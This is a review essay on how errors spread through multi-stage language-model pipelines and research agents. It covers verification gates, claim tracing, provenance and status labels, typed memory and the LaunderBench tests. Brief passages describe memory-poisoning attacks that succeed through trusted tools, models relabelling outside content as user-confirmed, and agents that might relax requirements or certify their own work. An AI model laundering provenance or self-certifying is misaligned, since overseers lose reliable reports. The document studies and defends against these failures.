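The third gate's escape rate was as high as 89.3% mainly because few errors remained for it to catch. In the pipeline with gates, only 24.6% of the planted values were still in the Writer's output, so the third gate, which caught 10.7% of all planted values, caught roughly four in ten of those left. Singh and Pawar take the escape rate to mean that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative, but in the first experiment, which had no gates, the number matcher found 65.0% of the errors in the Writer's text.

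The first gate was the best detector, but its effect alone is less clear because the study did not test a pipeline with only that gate. It flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% of the planted values still appeared in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without gates. The large drop came one stage later, in the Writer's output. The Analyst may have repeated wrong numbers beside their corrections, or the second gate's warning may have led the Writer to remove them.

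The design also favoured the first gate, because every planted error was already in the text when that gate ran. It could not have caught an error the Analyst made later, such as dividing the wrong two numbers.

### When errors fade

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues used a measure that can fall as well as rise. They ran 500 chains of language models, half with two models and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

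Their score estimates how much of an answer is *hallucination*, the usual term for false or unsupported statements that a language model generates. A program splits the answer into claims and compares each with a set of reference facts. The rule-based part of a claim's score is

r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ)

Here s is the similarity in meaning between the claim and the closest reference fact, ψ is the claim's resemblance to known patterns of fabrication, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A language model also judges each claim. The answer's score, H, combines both parts, averages over the claims and runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The *amplification factor* compares the ends of the chain:

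A = H(last answer) / H(first answer)

The hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two models, a factor of 0.84, and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three, a factor of 0.64. But factual accuracy, the agreement between an answer's claims and the reference facts, also fell in the longer chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The two results are compatible because the hallucination score is an average over the remaining claims. Suppose an answer has six well-supported claims that score 0 and four unsupported ones that score 1, for an average of 0.40. If the next model deletes two unsupported claims and one supported claim, the average falls to 2/7, or 0.29, even though the model has corrected nothing and has removed a true statement.

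Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The later model corrected the claim in 35.2% of cases and weakened a hallucination in 19.4%. It left the hallucination in place in 21.3% and made it worse in 7.3%. It deleted the claim in 11.4% of cases, and in another 3.8% it distorted or needlessly removed a factual claim.

The formula for ψ gives a value of 0.5 even when a claim resembles no known pattern, so a perfectly supported claim still scores above zero whenever λ is above zero. A score of 0.272 therefore does not mean that 27% of the claims were false. Similarity in meaning is also a weak test for numbers, because a sentence that puts Boeing's costs at $71.2 billion closely resembles one that puts them at $63.1 billion. The rule-based part could therefore miss the kind of error that Singh and Pawar planted, and detection would then depend on the language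 model.

The choice of models explains part of the fall. In the main experiment, the average score for LLaMA-3-70B is identical to the average for the third position, and the average for GPT-5.3 matches the average for the first. GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. The score could have fallen because LLaMA-3-70B writes answers that score lower, even without correcting anything. A separate test varied the order of the three models:

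| Last model in the chain | Final hallucination score (two orders) | Factual accuracy (two orders) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263, 0.271 | 0.772, 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286, 0.304 | 0.776, 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326, 0.338 | 0.789, 0.791 |

The choice of last model made a large difference to both the hallucination score and accuracy. When GPT-5.3 went last, the hallucination score was still well below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first, so revision probably does reduce hallucination by this measure. But accuracy was almost the same as the 0.792 GPT-5.3 achieved when it went first. Much of the lost accuracy in the main experiment may therefore come from ending with LLaMA-3-70B, a much older model, and not from revision itself.

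Adding retrieved documents to a single model improved accuracy more than adding two more models did. Jamshidi and colleagues report that the single model with documents had an accuracy of 0.815 in one comparison and 0.798 in another, against 0.769 for the chain of three models. The single model's hallucination score was higher than the chain's, at 0.352 and 0.333.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A model can correct a false statement about photosynthesis from memory, but it can't reliably correct a figure for Boeing's spending in a given year unless it has learned the right figure or can read the filing. The models in *Hallucination Cascade* received every earlier answer, while each stage in the financial pipeline received only the previous stage's output. In both studies, some errors disappeared because a later model left them out.

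### Errors inherited by deep research agents

Deep research agents, such as those from OpenAI and Google, plan a search, read the results, summarise them and then plan again. They can find new evidence in every round, whereas the financial pipeline read its source only once. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined six such agents on 100 questions. They selected most of the questions because two other agents had hallucinated on them.

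Zhan and colleagues reconstructed each agent's visible plans and summaries and split them into single actions and claims. They counted a planned action as an inherited error if it was plausible in itself but built on an earlier hallucinated claim. Inherited errors made up 0.2% of planned actions for Perplexity's agent, 0.6% for OpenAI's, 0.9% for Salesforce's open-source agent, 1.1% for Gemini and 1.8% for Qwen's. Grok did not display its plans. Zhan and colleagues call these errors "relatively rare". By comparison, 10% to 15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything the agents had retrieved.

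These low rates cover only the agents' plans, not false claims that reappear in later summaries or in the report. They are also too low to rank the agents, because a small rate of mistakes by the automated evaluator in judging actions could easily change the order. The evaluator's claim-checking component was 95.2% accurate on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset described earlier.

For three agents, Zhan and colleagues also linked hallucinations to earlier ones that seemed to have led to them. In Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57% of the source errors occurred in the first third of the run, which they interpret as a domino effect. Some of this early clustering follows from the method, because a source must come before the error it causes. If two linked errors fell at random points in a run, the earlier one would have a 56% chance of being in the first third (1 − (2/3)²).

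The links between errors are also uncertain, because the evaluator connected two false claims if one logically followed from the other, but an agent can make both mistakes by misreading the same page twice. The difference between agents is more informative. Salesforce's agent had fewer early sources and made a larger share of its errors late in the run. Replacing its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 on 20 questions barely changed the share of late propagation, from 43.4% to 42.7%. This suggests that the agent's design influences when errors spread, though it was a small test of one agent.

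### Tracing a false statement back to its origin

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, work backwards from the finished output. They represent a pipeline's run as a graph in which arrows connect each piece of text to the texts that a stage wrote from it. Their method then tests every claim in the final output as follows:

1. A language model reads the texts that went directly into the final output and selects the sentences that bear on the claim. Every sentence has a number assigned by a program, which discards any number that matches no sentence. The model therefore cannot invent a sentence as evidence.
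2. A language model judges whether this evidence fully supports the claim, does not fully support it, or is inconclusive.
3. The method moves back a step, to the texts behind the evidence, and repeats the test. After a negative verdict it searches the inputs of every text just examined, in case the model overlooked something.
4. The search ends at the original sources, or after a set number of negative verdicts in a row, called q.

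If the final verdict is negative, the method looks for the last point at which the claim had full support. The texts that supplied this support contain the claim, but their own sources do not support it, so the stage that wrote the supporting texts probably introduced the error. If the claim never had support and every verdict was negative, the method attributes the claim to the final stage.

In the Boeing example, the Researcher's, Analyst's and Writer's texts all support the figure of $71.2 billion, but the filing does not, so the error belongs to the Researcher. The Writer's text supports the explanation about supply chains, but the Analyst's calculations do not, so a trace would attribute that part to the Writer. The method tests claims separately because one sentence can contain errors from two stages.

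Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. People had labelled whether the sources supported each claim. The main results come from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The score below gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method | Book summaries | News answers |
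|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Retrieve similar source passages, then judge | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| Give Gemini 1.5 Pro the full sources | 61.1 | 49.8 |

The best value of q depends on whether missing an unsupported claim or raising a false warning does more harm. With q = 1, the method caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims in the book summaries, but only 44.1% of its warnings were correct. With q = 3, it caught 70.8%, and 75.6% of its warnings were correct. In a test on about a third of the claims, the method's advantage came from the sentence-selection step on the book summaries, and from both selection and tracing on the news answers.

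These scores measure how well the method detects unsupported claims, not how well it identifies their origin. Because nobody had labelled the stage at which each error entered, Metropolitansky and Larson instead checked whether different versions of the method agreed. Their rankings of the stages were fairly similar, with average correlations of 0.67 and 0.66. This agreement is reassuring, but the versions could all make the same mistake.

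With that caution, most of the traced errors entered after the first stage that generated text. In the book summaries, 20% entered at that stage, 47% at the next and 32% in the final summary. The news pipeline had five stages that generated text, which introduced 15%, 9%, 41%, 13% and 22% of its traced errors, in order. Because the traces start from the finished output, they miss early errors that a later summary left out. They cover the errors that reached readers, which are the ones a designer most needs to prevent.

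### Where to put the checks

A gate is most useful just before a stage changes a claim into a form that is harder to compare with its source. In the financial pipeline, this means checking the Researcher's figures against the filing before the Analyst calculates with them.

But an early gate cannot catch errors that later stages add. In the book pipeline, even a perfect gate after the first generated stage would have stopped only about 20% of the traced errors. A perfect gate after the second would have stopped at most 67% if it also caught errors from the first. Singh and Pawar found that the first gate catches most of the errors, but all the errors in their experiment were present before that gate, so the result does not show that errors usually start before it.

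Each gate should therefore test what the preceding stage added. After the Researcher, a gate can compare the figures with the filing. After the Analyst, a program can repeat the arithmetic. After the Writer, a checker can look for evidence for every cause or conclusion that was not in the notes. Because these checks differ, one may catch an error that another misses. By contrast, running the same number matcher three times found only five more errors than running it once.

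Other work describes the same weakness in general terms. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that checkers can fail together if they have similar training data or a shared blind spot, and that adding checking stages brings diminishing returns. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, notes that several models working from one wrong source may repeat its error, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a checker that depends on the same faulty tool as the stage it checks. The last two papers use simulations without language models, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how common it is.

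The pipeline also has to be able to act on what a check finds. At a gate, it can supply the correct value or stop the next stage from running. At the end, it can return the report for revision, but it then needs a record of which later claims depended on the wrong one. Singh and Pawar also recommend checking wherever outputs from parallel branches are combined and before a pipeline writes anything to long-term memory, where every later run could read it. They did not test either recommendation.

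If a team can run only one check, the best place for it depends on the pipeline. Checking the final output against the original sources can cover errors from every stage, if someone can act on the result. An early gate covers fewer stages but prevents later work from building on a wrong figure, so it suits pipelines that base many calculations on a few extracted numbers. None of these studies compared gates with an end check that could also make repairs, a comparison that would show how much timing matters.

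## What should a status label record, and who may change it?

When a check reveals a wrong figure late in a pipeline, someone has to find every claim that depends on it. To make this possible, a good status label records the earlier claims that a statement depends on, as well as the result of any check. The label below belongs to a claim about a made-up trial of a migraine drug.

| Field | Content |
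|---|---|
| Claim | "The trial enrolled 240 patients." |
| Status | Verified |
| Scope of the check | The number of patients, compared with the trial's entry in a public registry |
| Evidence | The registry line "Enrolment: 240", with a saved copy of the page |
| Checker | A number-matching program, version 2 |
| Date of the check | 1 December 2026 |
| Premises | None |

The label needs the exact wording of the claim, because "enrolled 240 patients" and "treated 240 patients" may need different evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a design for judging work against a list of criteria, attaches a type of evidence and the location of a source to every claim before testing it. The type determines whether a program compares an exact figure with the stored value or a separate model judges an interpretation after reading only the claim and the cited passage. If the system cannot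 retrieve the source, it rejects the claim without checking it and returns the reason. It stores both accepted and rejected claims, so an auditor can tell a claim that failed a check from one that was never checked.

The label should state exactly what was checked, because a phrase such as "references checked" can imply more checking than was done, as the four-stage example showed. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists five conditions that current systems tend to confuse: whether a citation is present, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the writer left out other evidence.

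The evidence must also suit the requirement being checked. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' work on computer tasks. For each requirement, the system specifies whether the agent's log is enough evidence or a checker must inspect the files. A log can show that an agent ran a command to repair a file, but a checker has to inspect the file to see whether the repair worked. The system also saves what someone would need to repeat the check.

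Status labels need dates because facts can stop being true. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give every claim in an agent's memory a period of validity and flag it as stale outside that period. They use separate flags for claims that conflict with other records and for relevant records that the person asking is not allowed to see. It makes sense to keep these flags separate from the main status, because a claim can be well supported and still disputed. For example, if two well-sourced records place a user in different cities, both remain supported, and the system reports the disagreement.

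### Rules for changing a status

The following rules are an illustration of how a pipeline could govern its labels, not an existing standard.

1. Every claim starts as unchecked.
2. Only a checker can mark a claim verified, refuted or unresolved, and it must attach the evidence it used.
3. If a check crashes or cannot open the source, the claim keeps its old status and the label records the attempt.
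4. A claim derived from other claims takes the weakest status among its premises. From weakest to strongest, the order is refuted, unresolved, unchecked, verified.
5. A reworded claim returns to unchecked.
6. A sentence that merges several claims keeps a label for each of them.
7. When a claim's status changes, or a source turns out to be unreliable, a program updates every claim that depends on it.

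Placing unresolved below unchecked is a choice. The reason for it is that someone has already tried to confirm an unresolved claim and failed.

Rule 2 stops a stage from certifying its own work. In Sun and colleagues' system, language models propose the checks, run them and review the evidence, but an ordinary program computes every verdict from the results. This prevents a model from declaring success itself, but a model can still choose a poor check or misjudge the evidence, and the verdict would then be wrong even though the program worked correctly.

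The labels must also be stored outside the text that models rewrite. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, condense an agent's observations into memories. When the prompt did not ask the models to track sources, at least 95.8% of the memories in one set of tests presented outside content as the user's own history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. Xu and colleagues therefore keep the source and trust level in fields that the models cannot edit. The words "user-confirmed" in a memory have no effect unless the software recorded a confirmation. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) has a similar rule that a writer may give its own text a lower trust level than it is entitled to, but never a higher one.

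These trust levels describe the channel through which a memory arrived, not whether anyone checked it, so a label should record provenance and verification status separately. Summaries must also preserve both, and the memory systems offer a precedent for rules 4 and 7. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory derived from several others takes the lowest authority among them and lists them all as origins. If the owner revokes an origin, every memory built on it becomes invalid.

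In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a memory system without such inheritance resisted false content from low-rated sources. But when the same content came through a trusted tool, the system gave it the tool's high rating, and every attack succeeded. When the content kept its original low rating, no attack succeeded. This protection also made the system ignore a correct update from a low-rated source.

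Merging can create false agreement as well as false authority. If five stages each summarise one article, the pipeline holds five records that agree. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) traces every record back to its original sources and counts those instead, so the five summaries count as one source. The count can still be too high if a missing link hides a shared origin, or if two separate articles repeat the same press release.

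### Three claims and a percentage

Suppose the notes on the migraine trial contain three claims, and the analysis stage calculates a percentage from them.

| | Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The trial enrolled 240 patients. | Verified | Registry entry |
| B | 36 patients withdrew because of side effects. | Verified | Results table in the published paper |
| C | 24 patients withdrew for other reasons. | Unchecked | A summary by the search stage |
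| D | 25% of patients withdrew. | Unchecked | (36 + 24) / 240, from A, B and C |

The arithmetic is right and two of the premises are verified, but D is unchecked because C is unchecked. A checker then finds 24 in the paper's text but 21 in a diagram, so C becomes unresolved, and so does D. Later the checker finds a correction from the journal that confirms 21. C becomes refuted, and by rule 4 so does D. The pipeline adds a new claim with the figure of 21, citing the correction as evidence, and recalculates the result as (36 + 21) / 240 = 23.75%.

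The drafting stage now writes, "Nearly a quarter of patients could not tolerate the drug." Rule 5 returns this sentence to unchecked. The sentence is false, since only the 36 patients in claim B, or 15%, withdrew because of side effects. If it had kept the percentage's label, it would have reached the reader marked as verified.

Rule 5 creates a lot of work because a drafting stage rewords almost everything. But the label includes the saved evidence, so the new check only has to compare the sentence with that evidence, without another search. A system by He and Yu stores each claim in a structured form, with fields for its subject, what it asserts and the time it covers, and releases a statement only if its structured form exactly matches a supported claim. Harmless changes of wording need no new check, but a program or model has to convert each sentence into the structured form correctly,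 which is difficult for ordinary prose.

### Where the weakest-premise rule goes wrong

Rule 4 is too strict about refuted premises. When C turned out to be false, D became refuted, but a draft that said "about a quarter of patients withdrew" would still have been right. A false premise removes the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. A better version of the rule would return D to unchecked and flag the false premise.

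Sun and colleagues make an exception of this kind for the final result of a task. For every earlier claim c, their system computes

v(c) = min(own check of c, statuses of all premises of c)

with the order REFUTED, UNVERIFIED, PARTIAL, VERIFIED. It judges the final result only by the task's requirements, because an agent can deliver a working program after a faulty explanation.

A claim may also have more than one line of support. If the paper's abstract states the percentage directly, D no longer depends on C. He and Yu treat a claim as supported as long as at least one complete set of its sources remains valid. A pipeline that recorded only one set of premises would withdraw a claim that still had good evidence.

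In other ways the rule is too lax. It ignores errors that enter with the calculation, such as dividing by the patients who enrolled when the sentence is about those who took the drug. The formula above avoids this by including a check of the derived claim itself. It also treats a conclusion from many verified premises as no weaker than any one of them. If each of three premises has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

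0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.86

and for ten premises it is 0.60. If the premises come from the same table, their errors probably occur together, which makes the combined chance higher, though never above 95%. A pipeline that knows its checkers' error rates could therefore limit how many steps a "verified" status may pass through before someone checks the result directly. And no version of the rule can allow for a premise that nobody recorded.

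### Tests of typed designs

Several systems assign each stored item a *type*, a fixed category that determines how later stages may use it. The most detailed set of types, from He and Yu, includes events that the agent observed, reports from a named source, interpretations, hypotheses and statements that come only from a model's training. A stage can turn a model's statement into a hypothesis but never into an observed event. Changing a type creates a new entry and leaves the old one in place.

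He and Yu compared three ways of deciding whether an agent may state a claim, using 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19 of them, the agent should have qualified or withheld the claim, for instance because a permission had expired or several records came from one source.

| Method | Unsafe claims released | Supported claims released |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everything in memory as fact | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
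| Use source tags | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Use types, sources, dates and conflicts | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The middle row is the most useful because it shows how many problems a simple source tag leaves unsolved. But He and Yu wrote both the cases and the rules, and the inputs were already structured claims, so the perfect score shows only that the software follows its specification. It doesn't measure how often the design would work if a language model had to find the claims in running text.

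In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a typed memory with language models. The system stores verbatim passages, search cues (such as names and dates) and claims separately. Only claims count as facts, and each must link to at least one passage. On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about 20 long conversations, the system scored 48.26 with GPT-4.1-mini, against 40.68 for the best of five other memory systems. It did especially well on contradictory information, scoring 32.3 against 20.6. On questions it should have declined to answer, it scored 37.5, against 25.0 for the next best.

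These are real gains on questions where provenance matters, but even the best scores were low. The systems also search and rank memories differently, so the overall comparison does not isolate the effect of types. In another set of conversations, a competing system did better on questions that required combining several facts. Linking a claim to a passage records the claim's provenance but does not verify it, because a language model writes the claim and the link requirement does not test whether the passage supports it.

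Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, link summaries to the original pages so that an agent can return to them when a summary lacks detail. For example, one summary had replaced "Sweden" with "her home country". On 1,540 questions, accuracy was 75.5% with summaries alone, 87.3% when the system always used the original pages, and 85.1% when a small model decided whether to consult them. Letting the small model decide took 61% less time than always using the pages. Zhu and colleagues report that it also used 54% less input text, but the reduction is 46% when the text that the small model reads is included.

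The links themselves made a modest difference. Without them, the system could still search the original pages, and its accuracy was 83.6%. On the questions where it consulted the pages, the links raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7%.

After consulting a page, the system can write a "verified" fact back into its summaries. A model extracts the fact with a supporting quotation, and a program looks for the quotation on the page. If the program can't find the quotation, it links the fact to a page that shares keywords with the fact, so a page reporting that 36 patients withdrew because of side effects could match a note that none did. When the system updates a summary, the new version keeps the links of both the old summary and the new evidence. A reader can still trace the sources but has to work out which one supports which part.

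Sun and colleagues' system has the strongest result on realistic tasks. They used it to choose among five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line problems. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, the system ranked a successful attempt first 30 times, compared with 24 for a method in which the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, scored the attempts. The comparison somewhat favoured the new system, because a successful attempt that tied for first place counted, and ties are more likely between a few verdicts than between fine-grained scores. The ranking ignored all intermediate claims, so this result is evidence for checking finished work directly, not for the weakest-premise rule.

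### PRIME's ledger

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a system in which recorded statuses control what an agent may report. The system checks records against an organisation's requirements, for example to decide whether a software vulnerability report is ready for investigation. Before looking at the record, it fixes the combinations of checks that would justify each conclusion, so the agent can't relax the requirements after a failed check. A vulnerability report might qualify with a description, a severity rating and an expert review, or with a description and a link to a published advisory.

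A program separate from the agent records each condition in a ledger as unknown, true or false. It rejects any conclusion that has no complete combination of conditions. Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks with the 2024 model Qwen2.5-32B. The score below rewards the strongest conclusion the records support and gives nothing for an unsupported one.

| Version | Tasks with an unsupported conclusion | Score out of 100 |
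|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the requirements and ledger, but no refusals | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Refusals only | 0% | 30.1 |
| Refusals, plus advice on what to check next | 0% | 45.5 |
| Refusals and advice, and the program runs the remaining checks | 0% | 59.2 |

The zeros follow from the design, since the same rules controlled the agent and determined the right answers, and every check was exact. The scores are more informative. Refusals alone lowered the score below the uncontrolled agent's, because the agent often stopped at a weak conclusion when another check would have justified a stronger one. With advice and automatic checks, the score reached the maximum possible on these tasks. The newer gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scored 58.5 with advice alone, close to the maximum.

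The ledger cannot correct bad rules. Khosravi and Huo also had Qwen2.5-32B write rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. When a program applied these rules to 1,999 trial registrations, 70 of its conclusions went further than an independent tracker supported, and 55 of them involved a type of deadline extension that the rules left out.

### A second check before a judgment counts

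Exact checks are not always possible, so Khosravi and Huo ran another 240 tasks in which the model had to judge some conditions from text, such as whether a trial accepted only adults. The program required a word-for-word quotation from the text for each judgment and rejected 72 of 370 for lack of one. Of the 298 it accepted, 30 were wrong, so a genuine quotation did not guarantee a correct judgment.

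They then added a second check, in which the same model, in a fresh conversation, received only the condition and the source text, without the original answer or quotation. The program accepted a judgment only if both answers agreed.

| Result | One judgment | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments accepted | 298 | 222 |
| Wrong judgments among them | 30 (10.1%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| Tasks with an unsupported conclusion | 4.6% | 0.8% |
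| Score out of 100 | 57.5 | 55.1 |

The second check refused 19 of the 25 wrong judgments that reached it (76%) and 46 of the 262 right ones (18%). Because the model was usually right to begin with, even this lower rate of mistaken refusals meant that most of the 65 refused judgments were right. The check caught all 12 wrong judgments about clinical trials but only 7 of the 13 about software security.

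PRIME correctly leaves a refused condition as unknown, since marking these judgments refuted would have been a mistake in 71% of cases. Under the rules above, disagreement between two readings of a text makes a claim unresolved.

### Blocking or marking

A pipeline can block an unresolved claim or pass it on, with or without a mark. In PRIME, blocking the 65 unresolved judgments loses 46 correct ones. Passing them on unmarked raises the share of wrong judgments from 2.7% to 8.7% (25 of 287). If they are marked, later stages can treat these 65 judgments, of which 29% are wrong, differently from the other 222, of which 2.7% are wrong.

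If later stages don't use the mark, the result is the same as having no second check. Passing on all 65 is then worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong judgment is less than about 2.4 times the benefit of a right one (46/19). That may be true of a list of papers that a person will read anyway, where a wrong entry wastes a few minutes, but it is very unlikely to be true of drug doses. If later stages use the mark, for instance to trigger a search for more evidence, marking preserves right answers that blocking would lose.

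Some true conclusions will also lack a complete set of checks. Khosravi and Huo adapted another system, HESP, which estimates the most likely conclusion from earlier cases. It gave the strongest supported conclusion in all 480 main tasks, but in 11.7% of them its own checks had not yet established that conclusion. Without information from earlier cases, it gave unsupported conclusions in 5.0% of tasks. Such educated guesses can be useful to readers who know they are guesses.

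Existing designs often base the requirement on how a stage will use the information. In Xu and colleagues' system, an agent can read a memory that came from a web page, but it cannot make a purchase based on that memory unless the user has confirmed it. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a memory library that never presents a claim as fact if its only support is third-party text. Such a claim can appear only in a separate block marked as unverified. A summary of mixed sources gets the trust level of its least trusted source.

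The same approach would suit a literature review pipeline. Unresolved claims can stay in the notes, marked as unresolved, because a later search might settle them. A gate can block unverified claims from entering a calculation, the reference list or the final text. When the gate rejects a claim, it should also report which check would settle it, since refusals in PRIME raised the agent's score only when the program also advised the agent on what to check next.

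## Do status labels restrain the stages that read them?

Passing on a doubtful claim with a label is no better than blocking it unless later stages act on the label. Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models usually follow a clear label when the prompt tells them to consider it, even when the label is wrong. Without a clear label, many models treat repeated claims as confirmed, and the summaries they write for the next stage often omit doubts expressed in the original.

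### Repetition mistaken for confirmation

A stage often receives several documents that make the same claim. If they all copied it from one source, they are no stronger evidence for it than that source alone.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, with web pages on both sides. Four models then read pages that opposed their initial answer. Paraphrases of a single page changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, more often than different pages did (63% to 68%). When the answer did change, though, it took more paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2 on average) than different pages (1.3 to 1.5).

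Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked models about invented people so that prior knowledge could not help. After one news report, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) accepted 6% of 80 false claims, and phi4 (14 billion) accepted 21%. With three identical reports from three invented outlets, the rates rose to 71% and 90%. When all three copies came from one outlet, the rates were 0% and 62%, so the variety of outlet names had a large effect separate from repetition. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, leaving little room for an increase. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64% to 76%, was small enough to be chance.

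Repeating a claim does not always make models more likely to accept it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models discount exact repetitions, and more strongly than the effect of a single message would predict. The two small models in the news experiment also accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Still, moderate copying is common in real news. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 using software that matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet.

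### One guess behind five pages

*LaunderBench*, a set of tests released in November 2026, examines what happens when several web pages repeat one badly supported claim. One scenario asks for the melting point of Karneth bronze, an invented alloy. Four pages present 924 °C as settled. All four cite a fifth page, a blog by someone who melts scrap metal in a garage and calls the figure "just a hunch". GPT-4o-mini read all five pages and answered that the figure was "widely documented across multiple sources".

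The benchmark has 100 such scenarios in 20 subject areas. In some, the citations form a single chain. In others, every page cites the origin directly, or two apparently separate chains lead back to it. Claude Opus wrote the pages, and GPT-5.5 confirmed that it had no prior knowledge of the claim and that the origin was weak. Ninety-six of the scenarios also have a control in which at least two independent primary records support the claim, such as a laboratory report and an entry in an alloy registry. Without the controls, a model could score well by doubting every claim.

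In July 2026, twelve models answered the questions and were instructed to state how well established each answer was. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each answer presented the claim as established. Five people also judged 72 of the answers, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4.1-mini's on all 72.

Seven models called the weak claim established in 29 to 96 of the 100 scenarios. The other five did so in 0 to 5 scenarios, and they accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so they were not simply rejecting every claim. Among the six models with the highest rates, 79% of the answers that called a weak claim established cited agreement between sources as a reason.

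An explicit warning removed nearly all of these mistakes. In another version of each scenario, a page that cited the origin carried an editor's note saying that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source. No model then called the claim established in more than 4 of 100 cases. The models could act on the claim's status when it was stated, although many did not infer it from the pages. But when the prompt no longer asked about the strength of the evidence, GPT-4o-mini called the claim established in 28 of 100 cases despite the note.

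The exact rates depend as much on the scenarios as on the models. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 96% to 37% on 30 new scenarios written by o3 and to 47% on 30 written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, although all ten commercial models stayed in the same two groups. Newer models do better. The inexpensive gpt-5-mini and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, both tested outside the main group, accepted none of the weak claims and all of the controls.

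A similar gap appears in a small set of 20 documented hoaxes and errors that spread by copying, such as the claim that the fictional Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. Given pages that repeated each claim, GPT-4o-mini called 12 of the 20 established and Claude Opus called 1 established. When the researchers added a page explaining where the claim came from, the counts fell to 1 and 0. Prior knowledge of some cases helped Claude Opus. For ten of the cases, the researchers instead added the unsourced Wikipedia edit in which the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini treated the edit as another source in agreement and called 7 of the ten established, the same number as without it.

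### Changing only the citation links

In the main test, a model can avoid the mistake without following any citations, because the origin page often includes a caveat about its own weakness. *LaunderBench* therefore includes 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page has the same neutral style. The scenarios in each pair differ in only two citations, so that all the pages depend on a single origin in one version and on two independent origins in the other. A model that uses the citations should accept the claim more often when there are two origins.

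| Model | Main test: weak claims called established | Main test: controls called established | Links test: one origin | Links test: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
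| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Only GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answers decisively when the links changed. Gemini, again tested separately, accepted 18% of the claims with one origin and 99% of those with two. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet had made almost no mistakes in the main test, but here they accepted more than half of the claims with one origin, so their earlier caution evidently came from the wording of the origin page. When the origin pages instead described the claim as a personal guess, no model called more than 4 of 100 claims established, with either one or two origins.

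It is sometimes reasonable to accept a claim that has only one origin. The neutral pages resembled registry entries, and one entry in a good registry may be enough evidence for a town's founding date. A model that accepts both versions may therefore have read the links and treated one entry as sufficient. This makes unchanged answers weaker evidence that a model ignores citations than changed answers are that it uses them.

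### Recognising a shared source without using it

Some models read the links but did not use them in their answers. In the 100 scenarios with only one origin, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified that origin 84 times when asked directly, yet it called the claim established 98 times. *LaunderBench* also gave GPT-4o-mini increasing amounts of help on 30 of the weak-origin scenarios. With a full list of the citation links, the model still called 22 claims established. That number fell to 6 with a list of the origins, to 4 with the model's own written diagnosis, and to 0 when the prompt stated the type of source outright, which left the model nothing to infer.

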